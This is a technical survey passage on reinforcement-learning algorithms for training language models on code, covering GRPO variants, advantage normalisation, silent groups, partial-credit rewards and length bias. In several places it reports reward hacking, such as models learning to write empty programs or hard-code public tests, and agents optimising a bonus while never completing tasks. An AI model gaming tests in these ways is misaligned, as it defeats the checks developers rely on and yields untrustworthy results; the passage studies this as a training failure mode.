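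Ahmadian and colleagues also compared the algorithms on dialogue and summarisation. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and leave-one-out REINFORCE did better than PPO on every dataset and model they tried. They argue that a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the estimates are less noisy than PPO was designed to handle. That argument should carry over to code, although they didn't test it there. The group methods do need several rollouts of the same task, which takes a lot of compute when each rollout is a long agent session.

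### Settings, and what current systems change

Two code-training runs show typical values. DeepSWE trained a model to fix issues in software repositories. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve contest problems and to write tests for them.

| | DeepSWE (2025) | Xu and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
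| Model size (parameters) | 32 billion | 1.5 and 7 billion |
| Tasks per batch | 64 | 128 |
| Rollouts per task (G) | 8 | 16 |
| Learning rate | Not stated | Framework default |
| KL weight β | 0 | 0 |
| Upper clipping limit | Raised | Framework default |
| Division by standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Bonus for varied output | No | Yes |

Learning rates in this kind of training are very small. *DeepSeekMath* and *DAPO* both used 0.000001. *DeepSeekMath* also sampled 64 rollouts per question, far more than either code run.

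Neither code run has a KL penalty, and the textbook notes that many systems for training reasoning models have turned it off. *DAPO* justifies this by saying that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the page for the contest model DeepCoder, adds that training runs faster without calculating the reference model's probabilities. Both reasons are sound, but they leave out the penalty's purpose, which was to guard against rewards that overrate some answers, as tests with gaps also do.

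The second common change is asymmetric clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the update from raising it further, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Symmetric clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* found that the policy's outputs became nearly identical within some groups, and raised the upper limit on the probability ratio to 1.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.8. If every batch took a token exactly to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one. Adding this change raised the score on a mathematics competition benchmark from 36 to 38.

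*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses the higher limit for code so that a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes all the tests, can get a large update. The higher limit also allows equally large updates for rare exploits that pass all the tests.

Developers disagree about whether to use an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output. Xu and colleagues kept it to stop the policy from settling on a few answers too early. Together AI removed it because, in its experience, the bonus made the output more and more random until training collapsed.

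Other variants change the ratio itself. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) uses one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of its token ratios. In GRPO, a clipped token drops out of the update completely, and according to the textbook, this can happen to rare tokens that begin an important step of reasoning. CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps every token in the update and limits only how much the ratio can amplify the token's contribution. GSPO and CISPO both came from developers of very large models, in which the ratios of single tokens can be unstable.

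None of these versions checks whether an update made the policy better. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check by comparing the mean reward of each new batch with the average over recent batches. The method reinforces the previous update if the reward has gone up and partly reverses it if the reward has gone down. The paper reports consistent gains, including on code. However, the check uses the training reward, so an update that spreads an exploit would also count as an improvement.

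## What dividing by the group's standard deviation changes

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO changes how much each task counts, and therefore changes the quantity that training maximises. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault.

### The size of a group's update

Suppose that k of the G programs in a group pass, and that a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is

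σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

A passing program has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ, which equals (G − k)/(Gσ). A failing program has the advantage −k/(Gσ). Let s₊ be the average direction in which the weights must move to make the passing programs more probable, and s₋ the same for the failing programs. The k passing programs together contribute k(G − k)/(Gσ) × s₊, and the G − k failing ones contribute −k(G − k)/(Gσ) × s₋. GRPO averages over the G rollouts, so the update is

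k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s₊ − s₋) = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

The last step works because k(G − k)/G² is σ². The result is the identity that Bay and Yearick proved. It describes the first update on a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect, and leaves out the KL penalty. It holds only for pass/fail rewards, because with partial credit or several reward terms, σ no longer depends only on the number of passes.

Without the division, the same calculation gives σ² × (s₊ − s₋). That is the update in Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed as a correction. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by rollout length. *DAPO* keeps the division by σ, but discards every group in which σ is zero and samples other tasks to replace it. For groups of eight, the multiplier on s₊ − s₋ is:

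| Programs that pass | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | Group replaced |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

All three methods make the largest update when half the group's attempts pass. A group with one pass gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore narrows the gap between hard and medium tasks, though medium tasks still get more weight. Some systems divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Every task then has the same divisor, so the relative weights are the same as under Dr. GRPO.

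### From the pass rate to its arcsine

Let p be the policy's pass rate on a task, meaning the probability that a sampled program passes. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is p, so the policy gradient without the division follows the slope of p. In a large group, σ settles close to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives

(dp/dθ) / √(p(1 − p))

This is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative with respect to p is 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p), or 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025) derived this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* With large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p over all tasks, while Dr. GRPO performs it on the average pass rate.

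Both objectives are highest when every task always passes, but they differ in how much a given improvement counts. Suppose one change to the weights raises a task's pass rate from 1% to 4%, and another raises a different task's from 50% to 53%. Both add three percentage points, so they raise Dr. GRPO's objective equally. On the arcsine scale, the first adds 0.202 and the second 0.060, so the first raises GRPO's objective more than three times as much. An improvement from 96% to 99% also adds 0.202, because the scale is symmetric around 50%.

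Even splits get the largest update in the table, although the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is smallest for them. The factor applies to each unit of improvement in the pass rate, and a pass rate near 0 or 1 changes little when the weights change. In the simplest policy, each task has one weight that sets its log-odds of passing, and the slope of p with respect to that weight is p(1 − p). Multiplying this slope by GRPO's factor gives √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 1/2.

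Other choices of advantage optimize other functions of the pass rate p. Davis and Recht show that training only on the programs that pass is approximately gradient ascent on log p, which favours hard tasks more strongly than GRPO does. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation is approximately gradient ascent on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). They see no reason to prefer any of these functions over the plain pass rate, and they compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

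### Silent groups

A group is silent when its programs all pass or all fail. The chance that G independent samples all pass is p^G, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^G, so

probability of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | Silent with G = 8 | Silent with G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Almost never |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 52.6% |

Dropping the division doesn't help here, because subtracting the mean has already left nothing to divide.

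Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates estimated from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would be silent. With groups of 64, the share would still be 17%, partly because the model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its attempts and 7.2% in all of them. These figures come from mathematics problems and one fixed model, so they are weak evidence of the rate on a given set of coding tasks.

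The figures for code are fewer and rougher. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), on training models to write fast programs for AMD graphics processors, calculates from a success rate of about 6% that over 60% of groups of eight produce no gradient. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If half the tasks had a pass rate of 0% and half had 12%, the average would still be 6%, but 68% of groups would produce no gradient.

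*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) reports that in 12 rounds of GRPO on coding agents, only 301 of 1,136 groups had any difference in reward. In one half of the data, 430 of 568 groups had identical rewards, but only 8 of these scored zero throughout. In the other half, 405 of 568 had identical rewards, and 319 of these scored zero throughout. The reward was not simply a test result, and some groups may have had as few as two rollouts, which makes identical rewards more likely.

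Rollouts in a group can differ a lot even when they all get the same reward. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group in which all eight rollouts failed. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without ever running any code, and a fifth ran out after a single failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, but had built their algorithm on a wrong description of the problem's state. A programmer would count those three as closer to a solution, but GRPO can't distinguish them from the rest using a pass/fail reward. The paper's method gives a teacher model information about the failures so that training can still use the group.

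### Replacing the silent groups

DAPO addresses this with *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups where every sample passes or every sample fails and keeps sampling tasks until the batch is full of groups with both passes and failures. Without it, the number of useful groups in each batch falls as the policy learns to solve more tasks, and the gradient gets noisier. DAPO added its changes one at a time, and dynamic sampling, added last, brought the largest gain, from 42 to 50 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

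A silent group contributes nothing, so removing it doesn't change which objective the policy optimizes. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that removal only rescales that objective. The benefit comes from having more useful tasks in each batch. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also reports steadier training after removing silent groups, and argues that having many of them dilutes the contribution of the other groups.

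This approach requires more rollouts. With the same number of updates as ordinary GRPO, Okonkwo and colleagues measured 2.9 times as many rollouts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 times as many for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.7 and 1.6 points, respectively. DAPO's developers argue that the slowest rollouts usually determine how long generation takes, so the extra ones need not slow training by much. That argument is weaker for coding agents, because each rollout also occupies a container and needs time to run a test suite.

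Avoiding silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, takes less compute than generating them first. Okonkwo and colleagues keep a running estimate of each task's pass rate and favour tasks likely to produce both passes and failures. Their method used 1.25 times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO and scored 2.8 points higher on the smaller model. For programming problems, *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a simpler step of sampling solutions before training starts and dropping the problems on which all of them pass.

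None of this helps if the policy can't solve the task at all. *MAG* (2026), on agents that use websites, reports that ten attempts at plain GRPO produced no lasting gain and that dynamic sampling failed because most tasks never produced a first success. The developers instead added successful rollouts from a stronger model to the groups. That model had solved 139 of the 407 training tasks in at least one of two passes. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the policy partway through a reference solution and adjusts the starting point so that some attempts succeed.

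### How many rollouts a task needs

A larger group is less likely to have identical rewards for every sample, which would give no update, and it also brings GRPO closer to the arcsine objective. For a task with a pass rate of 0.05, σ is about √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218, in a large group. In groups of eight, σ is often zero and averages only 0.117, so in the one-weight policy the task gets on average 54% of the large-group update.

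Bay and Yearick approximate this fraction as

1 − 1 / (8Gp(1 − p))

Setting the fraction to 1 − ε and solving for G gives their *group-size law*:

G ≈ 1 / (8εp(1 − p))

To get 95% of the signal (ε = 0.05), the approximate law gives 10 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5 and 53 at a pass rate of 0.05. The exact requirements are 11 and 69, because the approximation underestimates how many groups are silent at pass rates near 0 or 1.

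| Pass rate | For 90% of the signal | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

The law measures how closely a group reproduces the large-group update, not progress per rollout. For example, 69 rollouts are enough for one large group on a hard task or eight groups of eight on different tasks, and the law can't be used to tell which is better. The law also applies only when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the average of σ² over groups is exactly p(1 − p) × (G − 1)/G, so small groups weaken the update by the same factor for every task.

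The shortfall makes the extra weight on extreme tasks smaller in practice than in the large-group limit. For large groups, Bay and Yearick calculate that Big-Math problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. When they simulated training with groups of eight on 6,000 artificial tasks, with starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math, dividing raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Many runs use groups of 8 or 16, so the smaller difference is probably more realistic, although it too is based on mathematics problems and comes from an artificial policy with one weight per task.

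### Is the extra weight a mistake?

Liu and colleagues call the effect a "question-level difficulty bias". They point out that reinforcement learning commonly normalises advantages over an entire batch, which treats all questions alike. GRPO normalises within each question, so questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong count for more than they should if the goal is to maximise expected reward. They are right mathematically, but their experiments don't show that the bias does any harm, because Dr. GRPO also removed the division by length. Its main measured benefit was shorter wrong answers, which one would expect from the change to length.

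Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of adapting the step size to each task. A step along the slope works well only if the slope doesn't change much during the step. They prove that the slope of the pass rate p can change no faster than a constant times p(1 − p). When p is near 0 or 1, the slope changes slowly and a long step is safe, but when p is near one half, the same step could overshoot. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) lengthens the steps on tasks with p near 0 or 1 relative to those with p near one half.

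Their proof that this speeds up learning relies on the strong assumptions that each question has exactly one correct answer, which is rarely true of programs, and that updates for different questions don't interfere with each other. When they measured the interference in a real run, it was small at first but grew during training. Their results still fit the theory fairly well. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division led one trained without it by about 3 percentage points on an easier set and 7 on a harder one after 300 steps, though the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the division made no clear difference.

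In Bay and Yearick's simulation, too, the hardest quarter of tasks did better under GRPO, reaching an average pass rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But σ is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update at the same learning rate, and part of the lead could come from these larger steps.

The main objection is that a lone success gets the most weight. When k of G programs pass, GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of √((G − k)/k). If one program in 16 passes, its advantage is √15, or 3.87, compared with 1 for each passing program in an evenly split group. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that such a lone success may be luck. Guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options should produce about four correct answers in 16, so a single correct answer is no evidence of reasoning, but it gets the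 largest possible weight for a correct answer. A coding task with a yes/no answer and few tests has the same weakness, and a rare exploit gets as much weight as an equally rare correct solution.

Dropping the division reduces this amplification but doesn't remove it. The lone success then has an advantage of 15/16, against 1/2 for a success in the even group, so the ratio falls from 3.87 to 1.88. Wang and colleagues remove the amplification by giving every correct answer the same positive advantage, regardless of the group's other results. A small model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% with either GRPO or Dr. GRPO. The gains were on questions with few possible answers, and on open questions the method only matched GRPO.

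The formula is symmetrical, so a lone failure among 16 programs gets −3.87. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed that as accuracy rose during training, most advantages shrank towards zero while the few remaining failures got large negative ones. Such large penalties are reasonable if the failures are real. But if an overloaded sandbox rejects one correct program in a group that otherwise passes, that program gets the most negative advantage the formula allows.

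Direct comparisons of final scores have no consistent winner. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DARO*, trained three models with each method and averaged the loss over tokens in the same way throughout, which makes this a fairer test of the division than the original Dr. GRPO experiments. The average scores on mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 17.8 | 20.3 |
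| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 48.6 | 48.4 |

The differences between GRPO and Dr. GRPO are less than a point, so a developer could reasonably choose either.

All of these comparisons used mathematics or search tasks, and developers of code models have made different choices about the division. Together AI left it out when training DeepSWE, while Xu and colleagues kept it for contest problems. *AMDKernelVault* lists switching it off as critical. On difficult coding tasks, though, too much weight on hard problems may be less of a concern. *LEAP* (2026), also on programs for graphics processors, sorted the rollouts with non-zero advantages by their group's pass rate and found that a disproportionate share came from the easier problems when the model was trained with GRPO and had several turns to repair its code.

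## Partial credit and bonus terms under normalisation

When rewards can only be 0 or 1, a group of programs that all pass or all fail has no effect on training, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But many graders add smaller terms to the test result, such as a bonus for correct formatting or partial credit for passing some of the tests. Programs that all fail can then earn different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized update.

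### Why the size of a bonus can cancel out

Suppose eight programs all fail the tests, but four of them are correctly formatted and earn a bonus of 0.1. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so GRPO gives the formatted programs an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the developer cuts the bonus to 0.01, the mean and standard deviation both fall to 0.005 and the advantages stay the same. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.05 with the larger bonus and ±0.005 with the smaller one.

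The same happens with any bonus of the form λs, where s is a score and λ the coefficient that sets its weight. In a group where every program fails, λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage:

Aᵢ = (λsᵢ − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

If one of the four formatted programs also passes, the rewards are 1.1 once, 0.1 three times and 0 four times, with a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.353.

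| | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, with the bonus | 1.1 | +2.62 |
| Each of 3 that fail, with the bonus | 0.1 | −0.21 |
| Each of 4 that fail, without the bonus | 0 | −0.50 |

Here the bonus has roughly the modest effect its developer intended. But on a very hard task, most groups contain no passing program, and in those groups the bonus alone determines the update.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried two such bonuses when training models to program in less common languages such as Fortran and OCaml. They gave credit to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong output, and to programs that passed only the public tests. In both cases the models were very likely to learn an exploit, such as writing an empty program or hard-coding the public tests. They returned to rewards of 0 and 1, which were enough for learning to begin even from an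 accuracy of 0.09%. At that accuracy, if all tasks were equally hard, about 97% of groups of 32 would contain no passing program, so a bonus would determine almost every early update.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this effect in 74 training configurations, with predictions registered before the runs finished. The agents carried out household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), shopped in a simulated online store (WebShop) or explored a synthetic environment. In the main experiments, the agent also had to predict features of what it would observe next, such as its location. Software scored each prediction, and the agent's extra reward at each step was λ times the change in score since the previous step.

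Normalisation turned this small reward into large advantages. Over a whole episode, the changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the total can't exceed λ. In ALFWorld, λ was normally 0.1, and completing the task gave a reward of 10. But the training software normalised the rewards of single steps, up to 200 per group, and these varied even when every attempt in the group failed. In those groups, advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

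All eleven runs that kept this reward under unmodified GRPO normalisation failed. Training in the synthetic environment stalled near its low starting level, and the other runs collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict their next observation perfectly but never completed a task. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 led to final success rates of 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%.

Removing only the division prevented the collapse. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld were:

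| Training setup | Success late in training | Success in 140 test games |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward added, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Task reward only, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward added, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward added, normalised separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |

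The prediction reward brought no measurable benefit in any of these setups. The division also had to be removed from the start, because removing it did not revive a policy that had already collapsed. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but the policy did not collapse. Collapse therefore seems to require a signal that the policy can raise through its own behaviour.

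Wang concludes that the danger of a term depends on how long it keeps varying within groups, not on its size. By that criterion, a format bonus is fairly mild, because it no longer affects the advantages once all eight programs have the right format. Terms for program length or running time may never stop varying.

The algebra also applies to code, but the collapse occurred in text games and shopping tasks, and most configurations were run only once. A coding rollout often gets a single reward at the end, so a group of eight rollouts has eight values to normalise instead of 200, and no advantage can exceed 2.65. The bonus would still set the direction of the update, but the extreme advantages that Wang measured could not occur.

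### Restoring the intended weight

The table compares the three main remedies using the two groups of eight programs above. Each cell gives the difference in advantage between a failing program with the bonus and one without it, first for a bonus of 0.1 and then for 0.01.

| | No program passes | One program passes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 and 2 | 0.28 and 0.03 |
| No division | 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.1 and 0.01 |
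| Each term normalised separately | 0.2 and 0.02 | 0.2 and 0.02 |
| Bonus only for passing programs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Dropping the division is the simplest remedy, but it can leave a small term too weak to learn from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. After training with GRPO, 76% of test answers had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, probably because the correctness reward's wider range outweighed the format reward. GRPO had amplified the format reward in groups where correctness hardly varied, which helped here even though the same kind of amplification ruined Wang's agents.

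Normalising each reward term separately lets the coefficient control the term's influence again without making small terms negligible. *The Overthinker's DIET* (Chen, Yuan et al., 2025) proposed this for penalties on long answers to mathematics problems. It points out that correctness varies most on tasks of medium difficulty, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the length penalty there and strengthens it on tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The proposed method divides the correctness and length terms each by its own standard deviation before applying the weight. In the paper's experiments, this gave higher accuracy for a given answer length.

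GDPO works the same way but adds a final normalisation over the whole batch, which keeps update sizes stable as developers add more reward terms. If no program in the batch passes and there is only one bonus, the bonus's coefficient cancels out again. GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. With two rollouts and two yes/no rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better rollout earns one more reward than the other or two more. Before the batch normalisation, GDPO assigns twice the advantage when the difference is two rewards.

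The GDPO experiments included programming problems, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short answers that passed them all. On four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests after training with GDPO than with GRPO. Under GDPO, adding a third reward for programs that run without errors cut the share of programs with errors on CodeContests from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell slightly on all four benchmarks. GDPO also lost most of its lead over GRPO in tests passed, although its programs still had fewer errors.

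Separate normalisation did poorly in Wang's experiments, as the last row of the ALFWorld table shows. It limits how much a term can contribute, but still scales up small differences within that term to a standard size. If the term rewards the wrong behaviour, training still pushes towards that behaviour, though more weakly, as long as the scores differ at all.

Granting the bonus only to passing programs avoids this problem in all-fail groups, which again give no learning signal. It also works better than adjusting the weights when one reward is much easier to earn than another. On mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight of a length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, the GDPO-trained model's accuracy on a competition benchmark rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share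 of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

The condition doesn't cover groups where every program passes. If four of eight passing programs earn a bonus for being short, GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small the bonus. This is fine if all eight are correct, but with weak tests, the short programs could well include one that looks up the expected answers.

### Partial credit compared with all or nothing

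Partial credit for passed tests behaves like any other bonus. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a group where no program passes every test gets the same advantages whether passing 60% of the tests earns 0.6 or 0.06. Li and colleagues suggest that this division amplifies partial credit while full passes are scarce. That may explain why the early lead from rewarding the fraction of tests passed was much smaller in their runs with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, than in those with GRPO. At the end of training with RLOO, the model trained with all-or-nothing rewards solved 58.8% of problems within 16 attempts, and the model trained with fractional rewards solved 57.1%.

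The researchers also tested whether partial credit moves the policy towards correct programs. For 392 tasks on which every rollout had failed, they made one small update using the fraction rule, and the probability of a known correct solution changed by close to zero. When they added a rewritten correct solution to the group, the probability rose noticeably. In 225 of the tasks (57.4%), a program with an unsuitable approach got a positive advantage while a nearly correct program in the same group got a negative one. The updates from different programs in such a group largely cancel.

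Mistral's report on its reasoning models, *Magistral* (2025), describes a similar trade-off. When the developers trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with the fraction rule, they discarded only a third as much data for lack of reward differences, but the model's final score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, was 2% lower.

Part of the trouble is that easy tests outnumber hard ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that for 53% of the problems in one collection, more than 90% of the tests were ones that most of the model's programs already passed. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes only the nine easy tests scores 0.9, while one that passes the hard test and seven easy ones scores 0.8.

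The VeRPO method divides each test's weight by the approximate number of tests of similar difficulty. The nine easy tests together then count about as much as the hard one, so the first program scores 1 and the second 1.78. VeRPO also gives rarely passed tests extra weight and adds a separate reward for passing every test. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, with up to four attempts to repair the code, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 40.4% with VeRPO, 31.6% with ordinary all-or-nothing GRPO and 29.4% with the plain fraction rule. VeRPO without the partial-credit term still reached 34.7%, so partial credit does not account for all of the gain. Adding GRPO's division to VeRPO lowered the result to 38.1%.

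Zhang and colleagues keep partial credit small instead. In RobustTests, which also generates additional tests, a program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction passed. The difference matters when a group contains a correct program. Suppose one of eight programs passes everything, three pass 84% of the tests and four pass none:

| | Advantage, fraction rule | Advantage, RobustTests |
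|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | +1.26 | +2.58 |
| Passes 84% | +0.90 | −0.09 |
| Passes none | −0.99 | −0.58 |

The fraction rule reinforces the three flawed programs almost as strongly as the correct one. The RobustTests reward favours only the correct program, but still ranks the others when no program passes fully. Zhang and colleagues found that performance dropped clearly when the partial credit was scaled to zero, but differed little between scales of 0.05 and 0.20. The coefficient cancels in groups without a full pass, which would help explain this.

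The reward is meant to tolerate faulty tests. Even after automatic filtering, about 10% of the generated tests were invalid. One invalid test makes an all-or-nothing grader reject every correct program. With partial credit, a program that passes 39 of 40 tests still earns 0.0975 and will usually rank above worse ones. As expected, partial credit helped more without the filter (1.2 points on LiveCodeBench) than with it (0.6 points).

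The table collects the LiveCodeBench results. The test sets and training data differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| | All or nothing | Fraction of tests | Adjusted partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 33.5 | 33.8 | – |
| *Magistral*, 24 billion | – | 2% lower | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | 30.5 | 29.6 | 33.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 32 billion | 67.8 | – | 68.4 |

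The plain fraction rule has no lasting advantage in these comparisons. Adjusted partial credit does somewhat better, but the evidence comes from the developers of the two methods, and the gain for the largest model is small enough to be noise.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some rewards compare a program with the others in its group. Kadam's *Option-GRPO*, for example, gives credit for agreement with the other rollouts, and other methods reward variety. The proof that a baseline does not bias the gradient fails for these rewards, because each program affects the rewards of the others and therefore its own baseline.

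Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO optimises in this case. A program that raises the rewards of the rest of its group should get credit for doing so, but subtracting the group mean penalises it instead. With two programs, the effect is easy to see. The first is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first, so both get the same bonus and subtracting the mean removes it completely. For a bonus based on pairwise similarity or difference, the share of the proper weight that survives in a group of G is

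(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

This is 0 for two programs, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches one half. GRPO removes any reward that the whole group shares, such as one given to every program when at least one passes, regardless of group size.

For a symmetric bonus, a developer can compensate by multiplying the coefficient by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. But if GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, that correction has no effect in groups where every program fails. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail, five with the same wrong output and three with wrong outputs that each differ from all the others. Any positive bonus for agreement gives the five an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29, so training reinforces the most common mistake.

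Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which omits the division and bases each response's advantage on how much it changes the group's mean reward. They tested it on survey questions, where a 9-billion-parameter model had to reproduce the spread of human opinions using two samples per question. The squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49 with GRPO, because the model converged on the majority answer, and fell to 0.08 with Team-GRPO. They did not test it on code, where the goal is usually one correct program rather than a faithful spread of answers.

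## Spreading one reward over tokens and turns

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish the good parts of a rollout from the bad ones. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for rewards that depend only on the finished output.

Suppose the task is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The policy writes a program whose only mistake is comparing two numbers with ≥ instead of >. For the list [1, 3, 3, 5] it returns 4 instead of 3, so it fails. GRPO then makes the whole program less likely, including the correct loops and handling of empty lists.

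Correct loops that are penalized in failing programs also appear in passing ones, so these errors cancel on average. If every program in a group begins with the same line, the updates to that line cancel exactly because the advantages sum to zero. Once the programs diverge, separating the faulty operator from the code around it takes many rollouts, and longer programs contain more irrelevant tokens to average out.

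### Dividing by length

GRPO's objective also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose two failing programs of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.5. Each token of the short program receives −0.5/100 = −0.005, and each token of the long one receives −0.0005. Training therefore discourages whatever made the second program long, such as repetition, only a tenth as strongly per token. Among passing programs, the short ones get the stronger push per token, so the objective favors short programs when they pass and long ones when they fail.

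DAPO and Dr. GRPO both remove this difference. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which amounts to dividing every rollout by the group's mean length. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. If the group's mean length is 550 and the constant is 1,000, the pushes per token are:

| | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing program, 100 tokens | −0.005 | −0.0009 | −0.0005 |
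| Failing program, 1,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0009 | −0.0005 |

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every training text fills the same fixed length.

In a comparison on mathematics questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter than under GRPO. *DAPO* reports that averaging over the group's tokens kept length and randomness from growing unhealthily, but raised the AIME 2024 score by only one point, from 41 to 42.

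Other papers disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) confirms that a small model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones under GRPO's averaging. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, where the pushes from passing and failing rollouts roughly balance, and more in GSPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's averaging consistently produced longer answers than GRPO's.

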